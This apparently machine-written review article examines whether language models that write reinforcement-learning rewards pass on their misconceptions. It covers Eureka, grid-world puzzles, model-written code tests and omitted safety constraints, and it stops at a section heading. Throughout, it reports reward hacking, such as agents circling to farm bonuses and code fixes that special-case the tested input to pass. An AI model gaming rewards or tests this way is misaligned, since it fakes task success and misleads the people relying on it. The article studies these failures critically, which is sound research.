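# Whether language models that write rewards pass on their own misconceptions and values

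## How a language model comes to write a reward, and what is in dispute

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function scores what it did, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. For most of the field's history, researchers wrote the reward function by hand. Since about 2023, many have tried using large language models to write it, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can write both prose and code. A person describes in ordinary words what a robot, a game-playing program or another language model should do, and the language model supplies the reward used to train that system.

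The language model that writes the reward is the *designer model*, the system that trains on that reward is the *agent*, and the person's words are the *instruction*. Researchers disagree about whether the reward expresses only what the person wanted or also carries over features of the designer model, such as false beliefs about the task or preferences that the person does not share.

### The reward a person wants and the reward an agent gets

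At each step of training, the agent observes a *state* (for a robot, the positions and speeds of its joints), chooses an *action* and receives a *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual objective, which is to maximise r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later counts for a little over a third as much as the same reward received immediately.

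An agent rewarded only for final success often succeeds too rarely to learn. In DoorKey, a grid-world puzzle, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, and an agent that starts by moving at random is unlikely to reach it. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on an 8×8 version with only the final reward, and the agents succeeded in 2.3% of attempts. Agents trained with a hand-written reward that also gave bonuses along the way succeeded every time. Adding such intermediate rewards is called *reward shaping*.

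Shaping can lead to *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores highly on the reward without doing what the person intended. Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, imagine warehouse robots that earn points for picking up screws and learn to pick up and drop the same screw over and over. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes the problem more generally as an agent optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward and doing badly on the true one.

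Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a shaping bonus does not change the best policy if the bonus has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ gives every state a value, s is the state before the step and s′ is the state after it. With such a bonus, the robot gains points for picking up the screw and loses roughly the same number for dropping it. But Wang and colleagues point out that the language-model rewards in their experiments do not have this form, so the guarantee does not cover them.

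The *intended reward* would score behaviour exactly as the person wants, but nobody ever writes it down in full. The agent trains on the *written reward*, which is the code, rubric, test or score that the designer model produces. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) formalises a similar pair for language models. Its "ground truth" and "proxy" rewards each assign a number between −1 and 1 to an output, and training uses only the proxy.

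This gap existed before language models began writing rewards. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey by Booth and colleagues in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were sub-optimal. A fair comparison is therefore between a model's rewards and the often sub-optimal ones that people write.

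### Code, scores, rubrics and tests

A designer model can write a reward as code, typically a short Python function that takes variables from the simulator (distances, speeds, whether the agent holds the key) and returns a number. Cao and colleagues see an advantage in code because a person can read and correct it. A designer model can instead score the agent's behaviour directly, as GPT-3 did in *Reward Design with Language Models* by Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023). *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024) lists that study as the first to use a language model for reward design.

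When the agent is itself a language model, the written reward is often a rubric or a set of tests. A rubric lists explicit criteria for judging an answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model acting as judge assesses each criterion and a formula combines the verdicts into one number, so the reward depends heavily on the quality of the judge. Rubrics are used mainly where no automatic check exists, but *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that they are also used alongside such checks, for instance to penalise spurious reasoning steps in a mathematical answer that a right-or-wrong reward would accept.

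Tests work well as rewards for programming tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists unit tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code and check its output, among the standard automatic verifiers. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes systems that translate code from one programming language to another, with a reward based mainly on the share of tests passed. If a designer model writes those tests, they are the written reward, and the agent earns nothing for anything they don't check.

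The forms differ in when the designer model's judgement affects the reward. When the model writes code or tests, it applies its judgement once, before training starts, and the code or tests then stay fixed and can be inspected. When it gives scores directly, it judges each piece of behaviour separately. A rubric can involve a model's judgement at two stages, first when a model writes the criteria and again when a model, perhaps a different one, applies them.

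### Eureka, step by step

Eureka, a system built by Ma and colleagues, is the usual reference point for rewards written as code. It uses GPT-4 as the designer model and writes rewards for simulated robots.

1. GPT-4 receives a short task description, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", together with the part of the simulator's source code that computes the agent's observations. From the code it can pick up which variables exist. The prompt adds general advice on writing and formatting rewards, with nothing specific to the task.
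2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions, each independently of the others. Some of them do not run. In every environment, though, the first batch of 16 contained at least one that did.
3. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a separate agent on each working candidate, with the same settings throughout.
4. A *fitness score*, an outside measure of how well an agent does the task, ranks the results. The candidate behind the best agent goes forward.
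5. A program turns the training statistics of that candidate into text: the value of each component of the reward at intervals during training, plus success rates and episode lengths. GPT-4 receives this text with the winning code and writes 16 new candidates.

The loop runs for five rounds, and Ma and colleagues restart the whole search five times, producing up to 400 candidates per task. When they gave GPT-4 only the fitness values, without the statistics from the last step, the average normalised score on their nine single-robot benchmark tasks fell by 28.6%. Drawing more first attempts did not replace the loop, since 32 candidates from a single round did worse than two rounds of 16.

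In 2023, Eureka's rewards beat expert human-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The researchers who designed the tasks had written the human rewards, and the training settings had been tuned to suit those rewards, so they were a strong baseline. Eureka matched or exceeded the human reward on 15 of the 20 two-handed manipulation tasks.

Eureka searches hundreds of candidate rewards for the one with the highest fitness score, then uses the same score to compare it with the human reward. The result is good evidence that a language model plus a large search can find rewards that raise a given score, but it doesn't show whether those rewards achieve anything the person wanted that the score leaves out.

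People also supply the score. For the cabinet task, success means opening the cabinet past a fixed threshold. For the running humanoid, the score is the distance covered between one step and the next. The benchmarks' makers wrote these measures, and GPT-4 did not see their code. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the fitness score "may not fully align with human intent", and they ran a small test in which GPT-4 received a person's comments in everyday language on what was wrong with the humanoid's running, instead of the automatic statistics. Twenty students then compared videos of the resulting agent and the one trained on the best score-driven reward. Fifteen preferred the agent trained with the human comments, although it was slower and so scored lower (a forward velocity of 5.58 against 7.53). One task and twenty students are limited evidence, but the result points fairly clearly to a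 gap between the score and what people prefer.

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, regard Eureka's reliance on a human-made fitness score as its key limitation, because Eureka cannot determine on its own what counts as good performance. Their own method, LEARN-Opt, has language models also derive the performance measures from a description of the system and the objective, and they report results comparable to or better than Eureka's. But this change also weakens a check on the model's misconceptions. In Eureka, a reward based on a misunderstanding of the task will usually produce an agent with a poor score, so the search discards that reward. When the model also writes the score, the same misunderstanding can shape both the reward and the measure meant to catch it.

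### Three places where the reward can go astray

It helps to keep accounts of where a written reward parts from the intended one. The following identity is a bookkeeping device introduced here, not a finding from the literature:

written reward − intended reward = instruction gap + reading gap + coding gap

The *instruction gap* is the difference between what the instruction expresses and what the person wants. The *reading gap* is the difference between what the designer model took the instruction to mean and what the instruction expresses. The *coding gap* is the difference between what the model wrote and what it meant to write. For any behaviour, the three gaps add up to the difference between what the model wrote and what the person wants, because the intermediate terms cancel.

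Eureka's appendix contains a clear case of an instruction gap. The benchmark describes DoorCloseInward as a task in which "a closed door" has "to be opened", and DoorOpenInward as one in which an open door has to be closed. Somebody apparently swapped the descriptions, but the fitness scores still match the task names, since the handles must end up close together for the closing task and far apart for the opening task. A candidate that followed its description exactly would therefore score badly, and selection would discard it.

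A reading gap is easiest to see when an instruction is vague. Su and colleagues give the example of "agents should cooperate", which could mean that the agents share resources, keep out of each other's way or actively help one another. If the designer model picks one meaning and the person meant another, the reward is wrong even if the code is flawless. A *misreading* occurs when the model holds a false belief about the task, the environment or the instruction.

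Eureka's appendix has an example of a coding gap, in a task where a robot hand turns an object to a target orientation. After one round of feedback, GPT-4 proposed a penalty for large rotation speeds, to encourage stable spinning. The code sets the penalty to zero up to a speed of 5 and to exp(−10 × (speed − 5)) above it. The penalty is nearly 1 just past the threshold but below 0.01 at a speed of 5.5, so it shrinks as the object spins faster, which is the reverse of the stated purpose. The task score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, and nothing in the loop would have flagged the error.

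The gaps can run in opposite directions and cancel. Suppose a person asks for a robot to fetch a cup but forgets to mention the vase in its path. The instruction gap is then the missing penalty for breaking the vase. If the designer model adds a penalty for breakages unasked, it departs from the literal instruction but brings the written reward closer to the intended one. If it adds nothing, the written reward has an *omission*, meaning that it has no term for something the person cares about.

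Only the written reward can be inspected directly, so splitting the total means inferring the other quantities, for instance from the model's code comments or its restatement of the task. When a model gives scores directly, there is no code, and the reading and coding steps can't be separated. Some differences also do no harm. Shaping bonuses of the safe form change the numbers but leave the best policy the same. Being unlike a human's reward is also poor evidence of error, since Ma and colleagues found that several of Eureka's rewards were negatively correlated with the human-written reward for the same task, yet produced better agents. On the cabinet task, the correlation was −0.30, and the agent scored far above the one trained on the human reward.

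### Bias or common sense

In their survey, Cao and colleagues warn that biases in language models "may transfer to the designed reward functions" and lead to sub-optimal or harmful behaviour, though they run no experiment of their own to test this. They add that existing work on mitigation deals mostly with demographic, cultural and political beliefs, and that task-specific biases remain understudied. They propose, among other remedies, combining rewards from several language models so that individual biases average out. This would work for errors on which the models differ, but not for errors they all share.

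Others expect the opposite. Su and colleagues argue, under the heading "human alignment by default", that language models encode human preferences because they learn from text that people wrote, and that they can capture aspects of a goal that an engineer would overlook. Kwon and colleagues credit the models with "commonsense priors about human behavior". *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (2025) holds that hand-written rewards often miss subtleties that language models have picked up implicitly in training. *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent* (2024) bases an experiment on the idea. Its grid world contains items that are irrelevant to the goal but that an agent could disturb with bad or even catastrophic consequences, and the agent queries a language model for extra rewards that cover them.

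This argument is strong where a person could not list everything that matters, since no engineer writes a penalty for every object in a house. But Su and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their claim. Theirs is a position paper that proposes experiments to test the thesis, and its main evidence is how Eureka compared with human experts on fitness scores. Ma and colleagues, who built Eureka, interpret their results differently. When they started the search from a human-written reward, it did better than either the human reward or Eureka alone. They suggest that people generally know which variables matter, which is largely common sense, but are less skilled at building a reward from them. If they are right, the common sense came from the humans and GPT-4 contributed technique.

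Su and colleagues also concede that a language model can produce plausible but unsafe rewards, and that different models may write substantially different rewards from the same wording. *Auto MC-Reward* (2023), a system for Minecraft, addresses a similar concern. A reward written in one go depends completely on the model's understanding of the task, so the system's designers feed failed attempts back so that the reward can be revised.

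Both camps assume that where an instruction leaves room, the model fills in the reward with what it learned from text. Such an addition looks like common sense if it suits the person and like bias if it doesn't. The model would add a penalty for broken vases in the same way as a penalty for behaviour that it merely classes as impolite. The dispute is therefore about how often the additions match what this particular person wants, and whether anyone notices when they don't. The broader *relocation claim*, that using a designer model moves the alignment problem into that model without solving it, depends on the answer.

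### What it would take to show transmission

To say that a designer model "transmits" its misconceptions or values can mean three things of increasing strength, and each needs its own comparison.

The weakest claim is that the written reward contains an error. To show this, researchers need behaviour they already know how to score. They can write the intended reward themselves, withhold it from the designer model, and count how often the model's reward disagrees with it. This count can show that the model's reward is wrong, but not where the error came from, since a human engineer might have made the same mistake from the same instruction.

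A stronger claim is that the error matches a trait the designer model shows elsewhere. For example, a model might favour long answers in conversation and also write rubrics that give longer answers higher scores. A single match like this could be chance. A more informative test gives the same instruction to different designer models, collects many rewards from each, and measures the trait separately in tasks unrelated to reward writing. If the models with more of the trait also write more of it into their rewards, that is evidence of inheritance. This comparison does not help when every model makes the same error, because there is no difference to explain. In that case, it helps to reword the instruction, or to give it to human reward writers and see whether they make the same error.

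The strongest claim is that the trained agent behaves in line with the error in its reward. To test this, researchers train some agents on the flawed reward and others on the same reward with the error corrected, using the same algorithm and several random seeds for each, and compare what the agents do. An error in the code can leave behaviour unchanged, perhaps because another term outweighs it. Kwon and colleagues therefore report accuracy separately for the model's scores during training and for the finished agents.

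Experiments by Wang and colleagues give a rough idea of how much data the same-instruction comparison needs. They gave one detailed prompt to three designer models, drew ten first-draft rewards from each for two grid-world puzzles, and trained an agent on every reward. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the agents' success rates, in percent, over the ten runs.

| Puzzle | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
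|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2 ± 41.8 | 91.1 ± 28.1 | 99.5 ± 1.6 |
| KeyCorridor | 52.1 ± 44.3 | 84.2 ± 21.8 | 62.7 ± 39.9 |

The order of the models changes with the puzzle, and most of the spreads are very large. In a separate test with Claude Haiku 4.5 on DoorKey, Wang and colleagues trained ten agents on the same reward, and the success rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. When they kept the training seed fixed and used ten different rewards from the model, the standard deviation was 47.5 points. Two rewards from one model can therefore differ as much as one would expect two models to differ, and a study that took one reward from each model could reach almost any conclusion about how the models differ. Even ten rewards per model leave a lot of uncertainty. On KeyCorridor, Opus 5 leads Haiku 4.5 by 32 points, but the reported spreads imply a standard error of about 16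 points on that lead. These results also measure success at a puzzle, whereas a study of inherited values would have to score what the rewards contain, with at least as many samples per model.

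## How a misread task becomes a wrong reward

In DoorKey, the grid-world puzzle with a key, a locked door and a goal, the agent chooses actions by number. Action 0 turns the agent left on the spot, action 1 turns it right and action 2 moves it forward, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Door Key*. A language model could easily assume that the numbers stand for directions of travel, as they do in many other grid games. Wang and colleagues found wrongly mapped action numbers among the faults in rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote, and their prompt for revising a reward includes a reminder that the numbers are not directions.

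Suppose a designer model treats action 0 as "move left" when it actually turns the agent left on the spot. If the key lies to the left, the model might add 0.05 to the reward whenever the agent takes action 0. The code runs without errors, and its comments make sense. But the agent can earn the bonus by spinning in place, so training makes it spin more often.

### Errors that crash and errors that run

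Some false beliefs stop the code from running, for example when a reward uses a variable that the simulator doesn't have. These failures were common in early systems. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) reports that nearly half of the rewards from Text2Reward, an early method, failed to run on two sets of six robot tasks, compared with 24% and 10% of Eureka's.

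Crashes in reward code are also fairly easy to prevent. In *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (2025), a model wrote 100 rewards for each of six scenarios in which vehicles drive in a platoon, and almost 90% of the rewards ran. Almost all ran when the model first had to analyse the simulator's code, mainly because it made fewer mistakes such as using variables that don't exist. But a reward that runs can still misrepresent the task.

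*Auto MC-Reward*, the Minecraft system, tries to catch these less obvious errors with a second language model that acts as a critic. Among other things, the critic checks whether the code matches the designer model's stated reasoning. This can expose coding errors, where the code doesn't do what the reasoning describes. It is less useful when the designer model has misread the task, because code that faithfully implements the misreading will match the stated reasoning.

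In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a misreading of this less obvious kind. They asked language models to write complete training set-ups for simulated robots, including what the robot observes, what it is rewarded for and when an attempt ends. One task was to make a four-legged robot walk in a fixed direction. Some set-ups from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gave the robot its velocity relative to its own body but defined the reward by its velocity relative to the ground, and left out the conversion. If the code treats the first velocity as the second, the reward is correct only while the robot faces the target direction. A robot that has turned 60 degrees away makes half the progress it is rewarded for, and one that has turned 90 degrees makes none but still earns the full reward.

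### Three types of failure

The most detailed study of how model-written rewards fail, by Wang and colleagues, used nine grid puzzles and four simulated robot tasks. In the main comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a separate reward for each of ten random seeds, using a task description and a short summary of the available variables. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, then trained an agent on each reward. In the grid puzzles, each agent had 3,000 attempts, and its success rate is the share of the last 100 that succeeded.

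The table gives average success rates, in percent, for five of the puzzles. A "one-shot" reward is the model's first version. A "refined" reward is the version after up to three rounds of revision, in which the model received a trial agent's results.

| Puzzle | No shaping | One-shot | Refined | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
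| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

On DoorKey-8×8, one-shot rewards helped greatly on average, but the standard deviation was 47.3 points, close to the largest possible for ten runs with that mean. Most rewards therefore worked either almost every time or hardly at all.

On LavaGap, where the agent has to get past lava, agents did 26 points worse with one-shot rewards than with no shaping. The gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, going by the reported spreads, so it is probably real, though Wang and colleagues did not include it among their 12 designated statistical comparisons. A faulty bonus can evidently stop an agent from learning a task it would often have learned without help. People make this mistake too; on FourRooms, the hand-written reward had the lowest success rate in the table.

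When Wang and colleagues read the generated rewards, they found two recurring types of failure and a rarer third:

- *Reward flooding*: bonuses paid at every step add up to so much that they drown out the reward for finishing.
- *Misunderstood semantics or interface*: the model gets the environment's rules wrong, for example by confusing action numbers or using a variable that the documentation doesn't list.
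- *Weak shaping*: the bonuses are too small to guide the agent.

This sorting is meant to be descriptive, so it doesn't show how common each type is. Only the second type is clearly a misreading. A model that floods the reward or makes it too weak may understand the task but misjudge how an agent will respond to the numbers.

### A small bonus that outweighs the goal

One of the rewards for DoorKey-8×8 gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a high total reward but solving the puzzle in only about 5% of attempts.

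A bonus of 0.02 looks harmless beside a goal reward of nearly 1, but the agent can collect it again and again. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 at every step is worth at most

0.02 + 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.99² + … = 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.

Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), which is always less than 1. It also ends the attempt, so the agent can't collect any more bonuses.

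The figure of 2 is an upper limit, since an agent walking in circles must spend some steps turning. On a square loop with three steps forward on each side, the bonus is worth about 1.5. On the tightest loop, where the agent alternates between a step and a turn, it is worth about 1. The time limit lowers these values further. Even so, if an agent could collect the bonus at every step, the total would pass 1 after 69 steps. An agent standing right in front of the goal would therefore earn more under this written reward by walking away and circling, if it had plenty of time left.

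The same sum shows that a bonus the agent can collect at every step is safe only if it is smaller than the goal reward multiplied by (1 − discount factor). Here the bonus had to be less than 0.01, so it was at least twice as large as it should have been.

Another of Haiku's rewards for the same puzzle was a borderline case. It gave 0.2 once for picking up the key and 0.25 once for opening the door, but it also gave 0.01 per step for holding the key, which could add up to as much as 1, four times the bonus for opening the door. In a short trial, 29% of the agent's attempts succeeded. In its first revision, Haiku removed the per-step reward and added a bonus for reaching new parts of the grid, and the trial success rate rose to 67%. After further changes it reached 78%, and the agent trained on the final version succeeded 99% of the time.

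The original version gave one-off bonuses for the key and the door in the right order, so Haiku had correctly identified what the puzzle required. This looks like a coding gap, in the previous section's terms, since the code was presumably meant to reward progress but rewarded delay instead.

### Missing information or a lasting misconception

Wang and colleagues' data mostly suggest that a wrong reward is not a sign of a wrong belief that the model will carry into every reward it writes.

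As the previous section described, agents trained on different Haiku rewards for DoorKey-8×8 varied far more than agents trained on the same reward. This is evidence against a fixed misconception about DoorKey, which would tend to make Haiku's rewards fail in the same way. In a second experiment, which combined five rewards with five training seeds, the choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96% of the variance on that puzzle, with a 95% interval from 66% to 100%. The estimate for KeyCorridor was about 50%, but the interval ran from 0% to 90%. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, it was 7%, with an interval that reached 63%.

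Choosing among several attempts also worked well. When the researchers had Haiku write three rewards, tried each briefly and kept the best, success rose from 58.3% to 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8 and from 31.2% to 60.1% on KeyCorridor. Selection can help this much only if the model often gets the reward right.

There is good evidence that missing information in the prompt caused some errors, such as the use of undocumented variables and invalid action numbers. An automatic check found neither in any of the first or final rewards from the earlier comparison of Haiku 4.5, Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, where the detailed prompt gave the meaning of all seven actions and listed every available variable. However, the check would not necessarily catch a valid action number that was given the wrong meaning, as in the bonus for spinning in the opening example.

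#### What the revisions changed

The refinement procedure gives some evidence on the other types of failure. An agent trained on each version of the reward for 500 attempts. A program then compared the agent's average reward with its success rate. If the average reward was above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of attempts succeeded, the program warned of reward hacking. If both were below 0.1, it warned that the shaping might be too weak. Haiku received these warnings with its old code, the scores and a fixed list of common mistakes.

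To find out which part of this feedback mattered, the researchers removed parts of it. The table shows the resulting success rates in percent.

| What Haiku received with its old code | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 68.6 | 11.5 |
| Scores and the list of common mistakes | 87.6 | 70.7 |
| Scores, the list and specific warnings | 97.6 | 86.7 |

The list made the largest difference. It told the model not to add bonuses at every step, explained the action numbers and warned that a bonus of 0.1 might be too small. Adding it raised success on KeyCorridor by 59 points (interval 32 to 84). The gain on DoorKey-8×8 was 19 points, but the interval included zero. The specific warnings may have helped further, but the results were too uncertain to tell on either puzzle. So Haiku could avoid many of its mistakes when given a general description of them, without anyone pointing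 them out in its own code.

The jump from 58.3% to 97.6% on DoorKey-8×8 mixes the effect of better instructions with the effect of correcting a particular reward, because the one-shot prompt lacked the list. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test by refining the first drafts from the comparison of three models on two puzzles under the same full prompt. The biggest gain from refinement was 15.7 points, for Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, while Haiku's average on that puzzle fell by 5.6 points. None of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With ten seeds and such wide spreads, the test could easily have missed real effects, but it gives no firm support for a general benefit from refinement once the model has good instructions.

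#### When more information doesn't help

Missing information isn't the whole explanation, because adding information doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues normally gave the model short text descriptions of events, such as the agent opening a door. When they removed these descriptions on KeyCorridor, average success over five seeds rose from 55.2% to 86.8%. They suggest that the descriptions can lead the model to write rewards that are too specific.

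Feedback can also give the model false information. The warning about reward hacking depends on a success rate, but the two running and hopping tasks have no definition of success, so the program always recorded a rate of zero and reported reward hacking in every round. Haiku responded by removing useful parts of its reward. On Hopper, agents trained this way had an average return of 525, compared with 882 for agents that spent the same number of attempts on the environment's standard reward. The false warning was probably not the main reason for this gap, because the refined rewards still did no better after the researchers removed it.

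Je-Gal and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that documentation alone is not enough. They gave several systems the same task description, robot files and documentation, and ran each one ten times on each of five robot tasks. With Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, nine out of ten set-ups for the walking ant, the walking humanoid and the lifting task ran without errors, but none produced an agent that met the success criteria. A common fault was multiplying the reward for moving forward by scores for facing the right way and staying upright. This is a form of weak shaping, because an agent early in training that scores 0.3 on each would receive only 9% of the forward reward.

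A shorter description sometimes worked better here too. Codex produced a valid design for the humanoid in one of ten runs with the detailed description and in seven of ten with a stripped-down one. These results need some caution because Je-Gal and colleagues were comparing the systems with one of their own, a single researcher judged whether the designs were valid (without knowing which system had written them), and the failures could lie in any part of the set-up, not just the reward.

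A model may also misread a task that the prompt explains clearly. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026), a study of reasoning problems, uses the term "semantic override" for cases where a prompt redefines a symbol but the model still uses its ordinary meaning. A reward writer that knew DoorKey's usual action numbers could make the same mistake if someone changed them. One could test this by renumbering the actions, documenting the new numbers and checking whether the model's errors follow the old ones. If they did, the cause would be the model's habit, since the prompt would contain all the information it needed.

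### Evidence of faithful reading

A 2023 experiment came close to this test. Kwon and colleagues had GPT-3 score an agent's behaviour from a prompt containing a description of the task, the user's objective, a text account of what the agent had done, and a question asking whether this met the objective. A small program turned the answer into a reward of 0 or 1. For most tasks, the researchers wrote the true reward themselves and did not give it to GPT-3.

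One set of tasks used four simple two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-3 had to pick the outcomes that satisfied a principle such as equality or the greatest total welfare. Naming the principle improved its accuracy by 48% on average over a prompt that gave no objective. Kwon and colleagues then shuffled the payoffs so that moves no longer led to their usual results. The improvement fell to 36%, and accuracy dropped for most of the principles. They suspect that GPT-3 had seen the standard games in training. If so, its prior knowledge somewhat interfered with its reading of the prompt.

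Kwon and colleagues also asked GPT-3 to define each principle. It defined three correctly but got Rawlsian fairness, which favours the outcome where the worst-off player receives the most, partly wrong. Agents trained on its scores were always correct for total welfare and equality, and correct 75% of the time for Rawlsian fairness and Pareto-optimality (where no player can gain without another losing). GPT-3's mistaken definition may not explain the lower accuracy on Rawlsian fairness, because the agents did no better on Pareto-optimality, which it had defined correctly. Kwon and colleagues attributed its labelling errors to inconsistent reasoning about whether an outcome fits a definition.

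In the other tasks, GPT-3 had to work out the objective from examples. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The objectives were rules such as rejecting any offer below 30% of the total. GPT-3 could apply such a rule after seeing one example with a short explanation. Without the explanation, its accuracy fell by about 32 points. In a longer negotiation game, GPT-3 saw three example dialogues for each of four bargaining styles. Agents trained on its rewards were 46% more accurate on average than agents whose reward came from a small model trained on the same examples, and 4% less accurate than agents trained on the true reward.

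Ten people then tried the negotiation system with a style they chose. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated agents trained on their examples 3.72 on average, and agents trained on the same examples with the labels reversed 1.56. The reversed agents were an easy comparison, since they had learned the opposite of what the user wanted. Still, the study shows that even an early model could turn a person's examples into a reward that the person recognised, at least for objectives that fit in a sentence or two.

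The studies also gave their models different tasks. GPT-3 only had to decide whether finished behaviour met an objective, while Haiku had to write bonuses in advance and get their sizes right. A model that understood the objective and could judge behaviour well might still set bonuses badly.

### Tests that reject the right answer

When the agent writes software, a false belief can enter the reward through a test. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found that 61.9% of the new tests a language model wrote failed on the reference solution, which is supposed to be correct. An agent trained on such a test would get no reward for submitting that solution.

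The 61.9% figure comes from a rather special situation. Rajan took 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, and had Claude Sonnet 4 look for wrong fixes that would pass the existing tests. A quality score marked 11 tasks as needing repair. Sonnet 4 wrote extra tests for these, each meant to reject a particular wrong fix, and a program ran every new test on the reference solution. The reference solution passed 40 of the 111 tests and failed 65, while 6 gave no clear result, so it failed 61.9% of the 105 tests with clear results.

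The program discarded the failing tests, so no agent trained on them. The 105 results are far from independent, because they come from 11 tasks and each failure led to another attempt. Three of the tasks were also listed by mistake, because the supposedly wrong fixes that passed were correct, and a test that rejects a correct fix will tend to reject the reference solution too. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often model-written tests are wrong in general. Rajan cites some wider evidence from SWEPatchTest, a 2026 benchmark on which only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted correct fixes and rejected incorrect ones.

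Rajan examined six of the failures, all tests from an earlier run that had no check against the reference solution, and found a specific bug in each. One test concerned a function in Django, a web framework, that converts special characters into HTML codes. The test required the function to convert the codes back into characters, so an agent could earn the reward only by making the function do the opposite of its job. Another test, for the astronomy library Astropy, expected a piece of code to succeed where the library deliberately raises an error. These are misreadings in the strict sense, because the model was wrong about what the program does.

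A second model did not reliably catch the faulty tests. In the same earlier run, a language model judged whether each test would block its wrong fix, and approved 24. Of the 19 that gave a clear result when the code was run, five worked as intended and 14 failed on the reference solution. The judge and the test writer came from the same family of models, so they may have shared false beliefs. But the judge also had to decide without running anything, which would be difficult for a person too.

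Human-written tests can also reject good work. An OpenAI audit that Rajan mentions found that at least 59.4% of 138 difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks have tests that reject some correct solutions. Those tests do accept the reference solution. Rajan held model-written tests to the same minimum standard by first running each one on the reference solution, but this requires already having a correct answer.

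Tests can also accept wrong work. Rajan examined a public collection of coding attempts that had been used to train the agent SWE-agent-LM-32B. Each attempt was included because it had passed its tests. Rajan ran 873 of them beside the reference fix, and 169 behaved differently from it on a case that the bug description mentions. A language model judged 60 of these to be wrong fixes, including one that made an exception for the exact input that the test used. No person checked these judgements, and counting every fix that either this model or a second one judged wrong raises the number to 92. The tests were whichever ones came with the tasks, so these errors can't be blamed on model-written tests in particular.

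In 15 of the cases that the first review called harmless, a language model had written the bug description, and the attempt followed it more closely than the reference fix did. The mismatch came from the description itself, so an agent could follow it exactly and still differ from the fix that the task's makers considered correct.

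## Why safety constraints are left out

Most of the faulty rewards in the previous section contained something wrong, such as a bonus for spinning in place, but a reward can also be faulty because something is missing. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write a reward for a four-legged robot meant to run at 2 metres per second. The reward had a term for speed but none for holding the body up. In simulation, the robot reached 1.83 metres per second but ran with three feet and its hip dragging on the ground. A real robot using the same policy fell on its face at the starting line.

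An omission like this can come about in four ways:

- The person never stated the constraint.
- The designer model did not infer it.
- The designer model included it, but the search discarded that reward.
- The simulator cannot measure it.

An unstated safety constraint is left out of the reward only if the model also fails to infer it, so these two causes usually occur together. Telling the causes apart is still useful because they need different remedies. If the person forgot to state a constraint, adding a sentence to the instruction can fix the omission. That won't help if the search discards every reward that respects the constraint, or if the simulator doesn't model what needs protecting.

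### A robot that could run only in simulation

DrEureka adapts Eureka, the reward-writing loop described earlier, for real robots. Its two main changes are to add safety requirements to the instruction and to have GPT-4 also choose the settings for *domain randomization*. Domain randomization varies the simulator's physical properties, such as friction, payload and motor strength, during training so that the agent learns to cope with a range of conditions.

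Ma and colleagues tested the trained agents on a 5-metre track, using a small commercial robot, the Unitree Go1. Agents from plain Eureka averaged 0.0 metres per second. A human-designed reward and randomization settings gave 1.32. DrEureka averaged 1.66 across 16 randomization settings, and the best of these reached 1.83.

Plain Eureka had neither the safety requirements nor the randomization, so these figures can't show which of the two made the difference. The appendix has a closer comparison, in which neither method used randomization.

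| Instruction | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| With safety requirements | 1.70 ± 0.11 | 1.21 ± 0.39 |
| Without safety requirements | 1.83 ± 0.05 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

This is a direct test of the instruction, and the effect on the real robot is large. But each row is based on a single reward, the best from one search. The spreads show how much agents trained on that reward vary, but not how much the rewards would vary if the search were repeated. Rewards from the same prompt differed widely in the DoorKey experiments, so a second search without the safety requirements might have found a reward that worked. The team also didn't remove the safety terms one at a time, so it is unclear which of them kept the robot from falling.

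### Who left the constraint out

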